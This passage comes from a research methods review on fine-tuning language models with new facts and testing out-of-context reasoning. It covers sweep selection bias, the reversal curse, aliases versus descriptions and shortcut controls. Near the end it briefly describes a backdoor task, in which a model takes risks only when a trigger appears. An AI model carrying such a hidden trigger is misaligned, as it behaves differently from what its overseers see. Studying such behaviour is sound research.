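Feng and colleagues say they focus on the learning rates at which the effect occurs most reliably. That is sensible for studying the mechanism, which can only be examined in runs where the effect occurs, but it is a poor way to estimate how well the model performs. The lowest mean rank in a sweep is due partly to a good setting and partly to luck that can't be expected to recur in another run.

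Suppose a model has learned nothing useful and a tester tries 16 settings on 20 items. Each setting's mean rank varies around 9.5 with a standard error of about 1.29. If the 16 results were independent, the lowest would be about 7.2 on average, and there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one passed a test at the 5 percent level. Real settings share a model and a set of questions, so their results are correlated, and reporting the lowest usually exaggerates performance by less than this. Reporting the lowest point on a single curve also exaggerates performance, because it selects the best epoch just as a tester might select the best learning rate.

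Selection on this scale can't explain a mean rank of 0.00 or 1.80, so Feng and colleagues' claim that these models can use new facts is well supported. They also published the whole sweep for anyone to check. Their best figures are less reliable as measures of how large the effect is in general.

Dai and colleagues' results include a small example of such luck. They tried several variants of a new training method on Qwen2.5-3B and chose the one with the best accuracy on one seed, 20.1 percent. On the other two seeds, the same variant averaged about 18 percent, still far better than the around 10 percent from ordinary fine-tuning, but the seed they used to choose it gave the highest accuracy. They then applied the chosen variant to three other models without choosing again, which is more convincing.

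### Why one failed run proves little

A model that fails at one learning rate may succeed at another, and a lower rate is not always safer. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that high rates prevented models from learning to combine relations, while lower rates let them fit the training data first and generalize later. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the opposite in short runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, was 61.8 percent before training and 69.3 percent after one epoch at 5e-5. One epoch at 1e-5 instead lowered it to 58.6 percent, which would have made the training look harmful, but a second epoch at that rate raised it to 69.4 percent.

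Results also depend on the starting checkpoint. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to many checkpoints of OLMo 3 and tested inductive out-of-context reasoning, such as identifying an unnamed city from its distances to others. The ability repeatedly appeared and disappeared across checkpoints. In a prompting test, the model had to do subtractions after seeing examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The 32-billion-parameter version was right 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on common benchmarks was stable throughout. Merging five neighboring checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

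Wen and colleagues did not run FIRST-HOP, and results on a deductive test may vary less between checkpoints. But Feng and colleagues' main results come from one checkpoint of OLMo-7b, and part of its lead over the other three models could be due to chance variation between checkpoints. It is worth repeating the test on two or three neighboring checkpoints if the developer has released them.

### Paraphrases, more facts and other training methods

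Feng and colleagues train on one sentence per fact. Adding paraphrases generally helps a model learn a fact in a flexible form, though a few may be enough. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on a dataset about companies rose with the number of paraphrases per fact and began to level off at around three.

Paraphrases do not guarantee that the model will combine facts. Balesni and colleagues wrote 30 versions of each question and answer for their pairs of invented facts, and included solved two-hop questions for 450 of the 693 pairs, but models did no better than chance. Their tests with one invented fact and one real one were more successful, although they used no paraphrases. In preliminary experiments, they found that learning rate, number of epochs and paraphrasing did not explain the difference between the two set-ups. Putting both invented facts in the same training document raised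 accuracy above chance.

Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to write reversals and inferences from the training data, then added these to the training set. On the reversal curse, Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost zero accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and close to the maximum after fine-tuning on the enlarged set. This method is useful for teaching a model more, but it would spoil a test of out-of-context reasoning because the added text could state the inference being tested. For example, from "Grace Miller lives in Tokyo", the language model could write the obvious inference that people in her city speak Japanese.

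The number of facts seems to matter less than one might expect once it is fairly large. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on between 10 and 10,000 facts at once. Recall was at least 98 percent in every run, and accuracy on chained questions was between 8 and 18 percent in all runs with 100 or more facts. With 10 facts, the model answered two of five questions correctly, but five questions are too few to conclude much. A good result on 20 facts may therefore not carry over to thousands.

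In Dai and colleagues' single-question runs, switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of two Qwen models on chained questions from about 32 percent to about 60 percent, but made almost no difference for two Llama models. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may suit one better than the other.

Two methods from 2026 change the training loss. Dai and colleagues found that information about a new fact is often present in a model's late layers but missing from the middle layers, where the model would need it to reason. Their method adds a loss term that pulls the middle-layer state at the first entity's name towards the late-layer state. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two Qwen models, to 17 and 19 percent, and raised it by about a fifth for two Llama models.

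Shi instead adds a loss at the phrase that stands for the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. This loss makes the model's internal state at the end of the phrase resemble its state when it processes "Japan" in an ordinary sentence. On changed facts, the method raised two-hop accuracy from 30 percent to between 62 and 71 percent, depending on the model. On Balesni and colleagues' questions with one invented and one real fact, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17 to 49 percent. The highest expected score was 67 percent, the model's accuracy when the question named the real entity. Testing a model after ordinary fine-tuning can therefore greatly understate how well it could use a new fact.

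Shi also tested Dai and colleagues' method and found that it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models, with accuracies of 11 to 25 percent. This was probably not a fair test of the method, so it may not contradict the earlier result. After training, Llama 3 8B kept only 7 percent of its previously correct answers about unrelated subjects, which suggests that the setting was badly matched.

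### A procedure for choosing and reporting settings

Choosing the setting on one group of facts and measuring the result on another avoids selection bias. Shi made the design choices using 200 development cases outside the test set. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025) divides its data by wording, with 46 question templates for training, two for development and two for testing, but uses the same facts in all three. This guards against a setting that happens to suit one phrasing, but not one that happens to suit those facts, so dividing by person is better for FIRST-HOP. Feng and colleagues' longer list provides 80 more invented names for this.

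1. Write down the learning rates, the numbers of epochs and the scoring rule before training anything. Feng and colleagues' grid of four rates and four lengths is a reasonable start.
2. Pair a separate group of invented people with cities, and run the whole grid on them with at least three seeds per setting. Use different cities as well if the result is meant to hold beyond these twenty.
3. Drop the settings at which the facts do not reach a mean rank near 0, and choose the one with the lowest mean rank on the implications. If it lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
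4. Train on the test people at that setting with new seeds, and read the ranks at the epoch already chosen.
5. Give the result for every seed along with the average, and state what the seeds change. Dai and colleagues' three seeds vary the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights but keep the same facts. Drawing new pairs of people and cities for each seed would cover more of the variation.
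6. Publish the full sweep, including the fact ranks and the settings that failed.
7. When comparing models, search the same number of settings for each.

The number of seeds per setting matters as much as the number of settings. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning makes models lose their written reasoning, tests three learning rates with one seed each. This is enough to show that the loss occurs at more than one rate, but not whether a modest difference in results between two rates is larger than the difference between two runs at the same rate.

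When the budget allows only one model and one setting, the result is still worth reporting if the claim is narrow enough. A low mean rank shows that the model can use new facts after this training, while a high mean rank, when the facts themselves are at rank 0, shows only that the model did not use them in this case.

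## Comparing names, aliases and descriptions

A tester can ask about the mayor of "Tokyo", of "Japan's capital" or of "the city that contains Senso-ji Temple". All three phrases refer to the same city, but a model may rank the right answer first with one phrase and tenth with another, even when the training, the fact and the candidate answers are the same. The form of reference is therefore a separate variable to test.

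Comparing names, aliases and descriptions matters because writers seldom use the same words for the same thing. Suppose one document states that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another that a company called Latent released Pangolin. A model that has to reply as "Latent's AI assistant" can combine the two facts only if it connects that phrase with what it learned about Pangolin. The same problem arises with the safety tests that Berglund and colleagues were concerned about, since the prompts in a test would not mention the paper that describes it.

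### A chatbot under its name and under an alias

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code. They trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots doing their tasks, and then asked the models to answer as one of them. The score is the share of answers that fit the chatbot's task, averaged over the seven tasks. It measures whether a model acts on a fact, which is more demanding than a ranking test.

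In Experiment 1a, the training set repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, and the prompt gave the chatbot's name. The largest GPT-3 scored at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. Experiment 1b used 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17 percent. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing their tasks raised accuracy to about 40 percent with the best prompts. Without the paraphrases, accuracy stayed at the baseline even with these examples.

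Experiment 1c kept this training and added documents that linked each name to two aliases, in sentences like "Latent released Pangolin". These documents never mentioned the tasks, and the prompt contained only an alias. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9 percent. In Experiment 1b, it averaged 23 percent across the seven tasks with one of the prompts that contained the name.

The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the alias, nearly all the success came from answering in German, which GPT-3 models did on most questions under one prompt. With the name, under a different prompt, the largest GPT-3 never answered in German but did well on calling codes and antonyms. A perfect score on one of the seven tasks adds 14 points to the average, so the choice of prompt can matter as much as the form of reference. Comparing the two forms task by task, under the same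 prompt, would have been more informative.

An alias also adds a reasoning step. The model has to link Latent to Pangolin and then Pangolin to German, so a lower score could reflect this extra step rather than the alias itself. Greenblatt's results show that later models are much better at such steps when they know both facts from pretraining. But in Experiment 1c, the link and the task are both new facts from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues found that models still performed at chance when they had to combine facts of this kind.

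### Stating a fact and referring to it indirectly

The form of reference can vary in the training text as well as in the question. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 pairs of facts (for example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion) and wrote two sets of training texts about them. The Narrative set states each fact directly in ten different wordings, while the Referencing set conveys the facts only indirectly. They illustrate the Referencing set using real names, with a passage in which London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, followed by the sentence "The capital city of France is colored in green." The colors apply only within that passage and the other cities are random, so the model has to link France's capital with Paris to predict the color reliably.

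LLaMA 3 8B had these accuracies, in percent, when five solved examples preceded each question:

| Question | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

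The last question replaces the name Copperton with a description. Both models can answer what Copperton is famous for when the question names the city, but only the one with Referencing training can usually answer when the question describes it. The gap remained in a larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0 percent on the last question after Narrative training and 91.2 percent after Referencing training.

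Zhang and colleagues think direct statements mostly teach the model which words occur together. To check this, they compared the probability of the correct city after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after the same words with "not" added. The two probabilities were almost equal after Narrative training, but after Referencing training the city was clearly more probable without "not".

Another explanation is that training on the Referencing passages may teach the model to resolve descriptions, as well as teaching it the fact in a more usable form. The passages contain phrases like "the capital city of France", and the model has to work out which city each phrase means. The two-hop questions use the same kind of phrase. The advantage of Referencing text was also smaller on recent real-world facts. For the 8B model, Zhang and colleagues found multi-hop accuracies of 61.3 percent with the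 original statements and 74.6 percent with Referencing text. For the 70B model, the accuracies were 77.9 and 85.7 percent.

Zhang and colleagues partly corrected the Narrative models' weakness without new text. After training, they reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their pretrained weights, then trained on the same sentences again. This raised the 8B model's score on the last question from 38.8 to 51.2 percent. A comparison of test prompts should therefore use the same training texts and training method for every prompt, since either can change how well a model handles descriptions.

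### From name to description, or back

A name and a description also differ in which of them came first in the training sentence. This is the reversal curse again. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 models on invented celebrities, with sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name came first, and for others the description did. The largest model gave exactly the right answer to these percentages of questions:

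| Order in training | Question gives the name | Question gives the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 0.1 | 96.7 |

(The 50.0 is lower than the 96.7 partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

Training might make the right name more probable without making the model generate it, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of names. When the training put the name first and the question gave the description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. A ranking test would therefore also find a mean rank near chance. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because they kept the original order. Adding facts about other celebrities in both orders did not help either. Models can easily reverse a fact when the original sentence is in the prompt.

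*Taken out of context* had already mentioned that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". The SECOND-HOP facts avoid this failure by putting the city first and the mayor last.

Multiple-choice questions give a different picture. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six newer chat models on the same kind of sentences and tested them with both open questions and four options. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct when the question gives the description and asks for the name:

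| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The open-question scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the reply. The other scores are accuracies on four-option multiple-choice questions, where chance is 25 percent. The model that could not produce the name could usually recognize it, while the model that could produce it did little better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. The other five models show the same pattern.

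Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the models start their recall. When they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, at least 70 percent of the recalled facts had a name as their subject, regardless of the direction of the training or the question. When the options are four names, the model can look up each name and compare if training went from name to description, but those lookups fail if training went the other way. For example, one model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when it saw four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him.

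The SECOND-HOP sentences use the order that led to poor results on multiple-choice questions. A model that ranks Grace Miller first after "The mayor of Tokyo is" might do poorly on a multiple-choice version of the question. Comparisons between forms of reference should keep the answer format the same, since differences in scores may otherwise come from the format.

More recent work also finds the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found near-zero accuracy on reversed facts in Gemma-3 4B after ordinary training. When they trained the model on each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, accuracy rose to 45.0 percent on the invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on comparisons between nonsense words. It fell to zero when the hidden words never included the entity that the reversed question asks for. The successful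 models therefore had some training in producing that entity from the rest of the sentence.

Models' internal states suggest that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, even when it can answer in both. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a nonlinear link could still exist. If the two directions are stored separately, a model that passes in both may have learned two facts where a person would learn one.

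In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 random married couples and asked it for the wife of each husband. Accuracy stayed at about zero when they trained only on sentences like "The husband of Alice is Bob". It rose to about 50 percent when they used three kinds of training item that included descriptions such as "Alice's husband", with the final word as the completion: "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and "The name of Bob is Bob".

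These items add no information about who married whom. They give "Alice's husband" and "Bob" the same name, so a model that treats the description and the name as the same person can carry over what it learned about the husband's wife. The wording was crucial, because the model never learned to reverse the facts when the added sentences were "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". It often took a shortcut and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

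Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100 percent when the names were one-token numbers, about 50 percent for ordinary two-token names and 10 percent for three-token names. Two forms of reference could therefore differ in accuracy only because the candidates in their lists differ in length.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two entities in a sentence can produce a statement that does not follow from the original. "Grace Miller lives in Tokyo" does not imply that the person who lives in Tokyo is Grace Miller, since millions of other people live there. A model is therefore not wrong to give her name a low probability after "The person who lives in Tokyo is". A description used in a test has to pick out one entity.

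### Aliases from reliable and unreliable sources

How much a model uses an alias can depend on the text that introduced it. In *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as xyz for Cleopatra. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers that used these strings, such as when xyz was born, and on separate definitions linking each string to a person. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always named the person the questions were about, while those with the unreliable tag always named someone else.

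In a second stage, the model learned definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. All of these definitions were correct, but half had the tag that had been unreliable before. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. This difference held across 20 random seeds. The model had memorized both kinds of definition almost equally well, as measured by how well it predicted their text, but it used those with the reliable tag more when answering questions.

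The effect also depended on order, appearing when the alias came before the person in the definition. When the alias came after the person, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no sign that the model used the definitions at all to answer questions asking whom the alias stood for. A tester who wants to ask about "Latent's AI assistant" should therefore put that phrase before "Pangolin" in the linking sentence.

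They also measured the model's accuracy on aliases that the training set never defined or used. It was well above zero, because some questions, such as those about gender, have only a few plausible answers. Without this baseline, part of the accuracy on defined aliases would be mistaken for evidence that the model had worked out what they referred to.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar effect with two invented news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. When one source correctly described 75 percent of the chatbots whose behavior the training set demonstrated, GPT-3 repeated that source's description for 92 percent of new chatbots. The model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive. A test of several aliases is safest if it introduces them all in the same kind of text or randomly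 assigns a kind of text to each.

### Why 0.00 and 1.80 are not a comparison of references

The difference between Feng and colleagues' mean ranks, 0.00 on FIRST-HOP and 1.80 on SECOND-HOP, can't be attributed only to the use of names or descriptions. FIRST-HOP questions contain a person's name and SECOND-HOP questions describe a city by its landmark, but the candidates also change from languages to people's names, and the new fact moves from the first step of the reasoning to the second.

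The position of the new fact alone could explain the gap. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues studied a small network that could succeed when only the second fact had been part of two-hop training. The network had no ordinary pretraining, so this is only weak evidence about OLMo-7b, but it is consistent with the two mean ranks. The 1.80 doesn't show how much of it comes from the phrase "the city that contains Senso-ji Temple".

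### A crossed design

A fair comparison changes only the phrase that refers to the city. In a *crossed design*, every city appears under every form of reference, so an unusual city or mayor affects all the forms.

1. Choose twenty national capitals, each with a landmark whose name does not contain the city's. Feng and colleagues' list needs some changes, because Mumbai, for example, is not a national capital.
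2. Pair the cities at random with twenty invented people, and fine-tune the model on facts like "The mayor of Tokyo is" / "Grace Miller".
3. Rank the same twenty people after each of three prompts: "The mayor of Tokyo is", "The mayor of Japan's capital is" and "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is".
4. Compute the same ranks with the original model, before fine-tuning.
5. Check, before and after fine-tuning, that the model knows which city each description means.

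The prompt with the name repeats the training sentence word for word, so a rank of 0 there may reflect a memorized string. A fourth prompt, such as "The mayor of the city that people call Tokyo is", helps separate the effect of new wording from that of a description. If the ranks are already poor with this prompt, the model has trouble with any change to the sentence.

For step 5, the earlier check of the known hop in SECOND-HOP needs a second prompt, "Japan's capital is". Unless the right city ranks first after both prompts, the item should be dropped from all three conditions. If it were dropped only from the condition where it failed, the three means would be computed over different sets of cities.

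A model can pass the check and still be unable to use the description. Yang and colleagues followed OLMo 7B through 557 pretraining checkpoints. In 110 cases, the model knew both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing, but it answered the two-hop question at some point in only 13 of them. In Mehri and Schütze's terms, the link from the temple to Tokyo may be inert. The crossed design is meant to detect such a link. Without the check, an inert link would look the same as not knowing the temple.

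### Paired differences and the untrained model

Here are invented ranks for five of the twenty cities. "Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning.

| City | Name, before | Capital, before | Landmark, before | Name, after | Capital, after | Landmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 12 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cairo | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Madrid | 17 | 15 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Hanoi | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
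| Rome | 6 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

After fine-tuning, using a city's landmark instead of its name worsens the rank by 1, 0, 6, 4 and 0 places across the five cities, an average of 2.2. Using the capital description instead of the name worsens it by an average of 0.4. Madrid and Hanoi account for most of the landmark difference, so the tester should look at those two landmarks before drawing a general conclusion.

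The most useful comparison may be between the two descriptions. Both require one extra step, from the description to the city, so the number of steps cannot explain why the landmark is 1.8 places worse than the capital. The model may have a weaker link from the landmark to the city, or the longer phrase may make the task harder. Testing two or three landmarks per city, in phrases of different lengths, would help distinguish between these explanations.

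The original model's ranks show whether a prompt favored the right names by accident. Write a for a rank after fine-tuning and b for a rank before it. The adjusted cost of a description for city i is

cᵢ = (aᵢ,description − aᵢ,name) − (bᵢ,description − bᵢ,name)

The average is 2.2 − (9.4 − 9.2) = 2.0 for the landmark and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the capital. The correction is small because random pairing keeps every prompt near chance before training.

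Only the average of the adjusted costs is worth interpreting. For single cities, the plain difference in rank after fine-tuning is the better guide. Rome, for example, has rank 0 after fine-tuning with both the name and the landmark, so the form of reference made no difference to the result. Its adjusted cost is 0 − (9 − 6) = −3, as if the landmark had helped, because the name started closer to the top with one prompt than with the other and no rank can go below 0.

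The test with randomly flipped signs, described earlier for comparing two models, can also compare two prompts. In this small example, the landmark and the name give different ranks for only three cities, all in the same direction, so the one-sided p-value is 1/8, too weak to support a claim. With all twenty cities, the test can detect whether one prompt consistently gives worse ranks. The tester should also repeat the comparison with new seeds and new pairs of cities and people.

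### Extending the design

A tester with a larger budget can also vary the training text. The tester trains one copy of the model on facts that use city names, another on facts that use phrases like "Japan's capital" and a third on facts that use landmarks, then asks each copy all three kinds of question. If a copy trained on "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is" / "Grace Miller" ranks her first after the same words, the landmark phrase is not too difficult in itself. If the copy trained on "Tokyo" then does poorly with the landmark, the difficulty is in connecting the two phrases. The opposite direction, from landmark in training to name in the question, is also worth testing, since a model may manage only one of them.

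To include an alias that is new to the model, the tester can invent a nickname for each city and train the model on sentences that give the nickname first and then the real name. A question that uses the nickname depends on two new facts, the nickname and the mayor, so its ranks belong in a separate column from those for "Japan's capital", where only the mayor is new.

Testing the effect of the new fact's position requires a separate experiment that uses languages as the candidates throughout. FIRST-HOP already has the new fact in the first step. To put it in the second step, the tester could train the model on "The new opera in Tokyo is in" / "Swahili", with languages assigned at random, and ask about the new opera in the city that contains Senso-ji Temple. The two tests would not match perfectly, because this training text contains the languages and the model may favour Japanese for anything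 in Tokyo. But they would use the same twenty candidates, unlike the tests behind the comparison of 0.00 with 1.80.

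## Ruling out association, shortcuts and missing skills

When "Japanese" ranks first for Grace Miller, the model may have retrieved her city and then the city's language, or it may have relied on a loose association between her name and Japan or on a direct link in the training text. A mean rank near chance is also ambiguous, because some models can't answer such a question even with the facts in the prompt. A tester can distinguish many of these explanations with the right control, because they would produce different patterns of ranks.

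### Real and arbitrary pairs

Huang and colleagues tested whether models need a real connection between a fact and its implication. They divided 100 invented names into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training set contained the facts for all 100 people but the implications for only four people in each group, and the test covered the implications for the other 80.

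In one dataset, the pairs of cities and languages are real. A counterfactual version gives every city a wrong language, so that people who live in Paris speak Mandarin. Three more datasets pair things that have no causal connection: country of birth with a programming language, profession with a disliked color, and sport with a kind of music. These are the mean ranks on the test people, with standard errors over three runs in parentheses:

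| Pairs | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and real language | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.01) |
| City and wrong language | 0.19 (0.20) | 1.18 (0.61) | 2.10 (0.01) | 1.33 (0.49) | 4.55 (2.33) |
| Country and programming language | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.10) | 1.48 (0.52) | 0.15 (0.13) | 3.63 (1.10) |
| Profession and disliked color | 1.64 (0.01) | 0.93 (0.21) | 1.15 (0.56) | 1.84 (0.23) | 0.82 (0.34) |
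| Sport and music | 0.56 (0.01) | 0.63 (0.22) | 1.28 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.08) |

A model that has learned only which kind of word fits the sentence gets a test rank of 2.0 on this list of ten candidates. Of the 20 results for false or arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2.0, and 12 are more than two standard errors below it. These results somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and dataset and reported the one with the lowest test rank. Still, four examples of a rule were often enough for a model to apply it to new people, whether or not the rule made sense.

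The result also holds for real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. This time the training set included the implications for half of the people. With ten birthplaces and ten sports on the list, knowing only that the answer is a sport gives a mean rank of 4.5. The five models had mean ranks between 0.68 and 3.30. (The standard error given for Llama, 4.26 on a mean of 2.29, can't be right. Ranks are never negative, so the standard error over three runs cannot exceed the mean.)

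### How one mechanism could produce both

Huang and colleagues call the conclusions drawn from arbitrary pairs "hallucinations" and argue that the same mechanism produces both these and the valid conclusions. To show how this could work, they analyzed a transformer with a single attention layer, in which a matrix W converts a person and a relation into a score for each answer.

They trained two versions. In one, W is a single matrix of adjustable numbers. In the other, it is the product of two matrices, W = W_O W_Vᵀ, which training adjusts separately, as in an ordinary transformer. The two versions can represent the same functions and both fit the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices gets the implications right for the test people.

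Many choices of W fit the data, and the difference comes from which one gradient descent tends towards. With a single matrix, it tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. No training example links a test person, such as Raul, to any implication, so his entries for all the implications stay equal and the model can only guess. With two matrices, it tends towards the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is small when a few shared patterns account for most of the matrix. If Raul lives in Paris, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm gives him entries similar to those of other people there, so the model also predicts their implication for him.

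Let m_train be the number of people in each group whose implications are in the training set, and m_test the number whose implications are not. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the right answer for a test person beats every wrong one by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

on a scale where the right answers in training win by at least 1. With four and 16 people, as in the experiment with the five language models, the bound is 0.5. It depends only on how many examples the model gets. It is the same for French and for a programming language, which is why the mechanism can produce valid inferences and hallucinations alike.

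This is a proof about a toy model with one layer and one token per entity, so it can't establish that large models work the same way. All five models also probably learned the real pairs in pretraining, for example that people in Paris speak French. OLMo-7b had a mean rank of 0.00 on FIRST-HOP without any implications in the training set. The near-perfect results for real languages may therefore depend little on the 20 people whose languages were in Huang and colleagues' training set.

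The wrong languages help separate the two sources, because pretraining favors French for Paris while the new examples favor Mandarin. A model that follows only the new examples gets a mean rank of 0. One that ranks the real language first and orders the other four at random gets 2.5. Gemma, at 0.19, almost always follows the new examples. Mistral, at 2.10, mostly does not, and OLMo and Llama are in between. Qwen's 4.55 is worse than following either source would give and close to the score for a random ordering of all ten candidates, so training may have damaged the model in some runs.

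For FIRST-HOP, the bound is zero because m_train is zero, so the model can't have learned the rule from the fine-tuning data. If it relies on an association between cities and languages, that association comes from pretraining, which is when Feng and colleagues think models learn to use new facts.

### Is "reasoning" the wrong word?

One objection is that a process is not reasoning if it would link Parisians to a programming language as readily as to French, since it never checks whether the conclusion follows. Huang and colleagues' toy model also does not take two steps. Transformers need at least two attention layers for general multi-hop reasoning, and the toy model avoids this requirement by treating people who share a city alike.

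But the arbitrary conclusions are reasonable given the training data. If a text mentions four people born in Brazil and all four code in Assembly, a reader with no other information should expect the same of a fifth. The ranking test also counts "Assembly" as the right answer. A person would hesitate because of background knowledge about how people choose programming languages. All five models did best on the real pairs, which suggests that background knowledge has a similar but weaker effect on them.

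Evans uses "reasoning" to cover probabilistic and inductive inference as well as logical deduction, and by that standard the word fits both kinds of result. The label is defensible as long as it describes only the conclusion the model reaches, not the steps inside the model. A claim about those steps needs evidence from inside the model, such as Feng and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers.

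### Does the model use the relation?

FIRST-HOP can't detect a cruder form of association. Training on "Grace Miller lives in Tokyo" might make everything connected with Tokyo more probable after her name, regardless of the question. Since each city has only one language on the list, "Japanese" would rank first whether the model inferred her language or only made this association.

To test for this, the tester can give each place two answers of the same kind. Take ten countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Turkey, Australia, Canada and Morocco. Train the model on facts like "Grace Miller lives in" / "Turkey", and rank all twenty cities after two prompts:

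- "The capital of the country Grace Miller lives in is" / "Ankara"
- "The largest city in the country Grace Miller lives in is" / "Istanbul"

If the model only associates her name with Turkey, both Turkish cities will rank above the other 18, in the same order after both prompts. The right answer will have rank 0 for one question and rank 1 for the other, so the mean rank will be 0.5. That looks excellent on a list of twenty, but the top-1 accuracy is only 50 percent. A model that uses the relation reverses the order of the two cities between the prompts and gets a mean rank of 0. Before fine-tuning, the tester should check that the model passes when the prompts name Turkey directly, because many people, and perhaps some models, think Istanbul is the capital.

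### A general shift in the output

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers in a way that doesn't depend on which person the question is about. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal state to push its output in some direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning often does little more than add such a vector.

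They trained Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on four tasks from earlier research:

- In the risk task, the model learns to choose the risky option every time, or the safe one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.
- In the backdoor task, it learns to take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger, and then has to report that it has such a trigger.
- In the locations task, it learns distances and directions between known cities and a city with a code name, and then has to identify that city.
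- In the functions task, it learns inputs and outputs of a function with a code name, and then has to describe the function.

For every task except the backdoor, Wang and colleagues examined what LoRA, restricted to one layer, added to the model's state at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along a single line, so the fine-tuning pushed the state in the same direction, or the exact opposite one, even in text unrelated to the task. They also trained a steering vector from scratch, without LoRA, and it did at least as well as LoRA on the same three tasks. For a model trained to be safe, the words that the vector promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

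Such a vector explains the risk task well, since every training example there has the same underlying answer. If all twenty people in FIRST-HOP lived in Tokyo, a general push towards Japanese would also give a perfect mean rank, even if the model ignored their names. In fact, each person has a different answer, so raising the same candidates after every prompt leaves the mean rank near 9.5.

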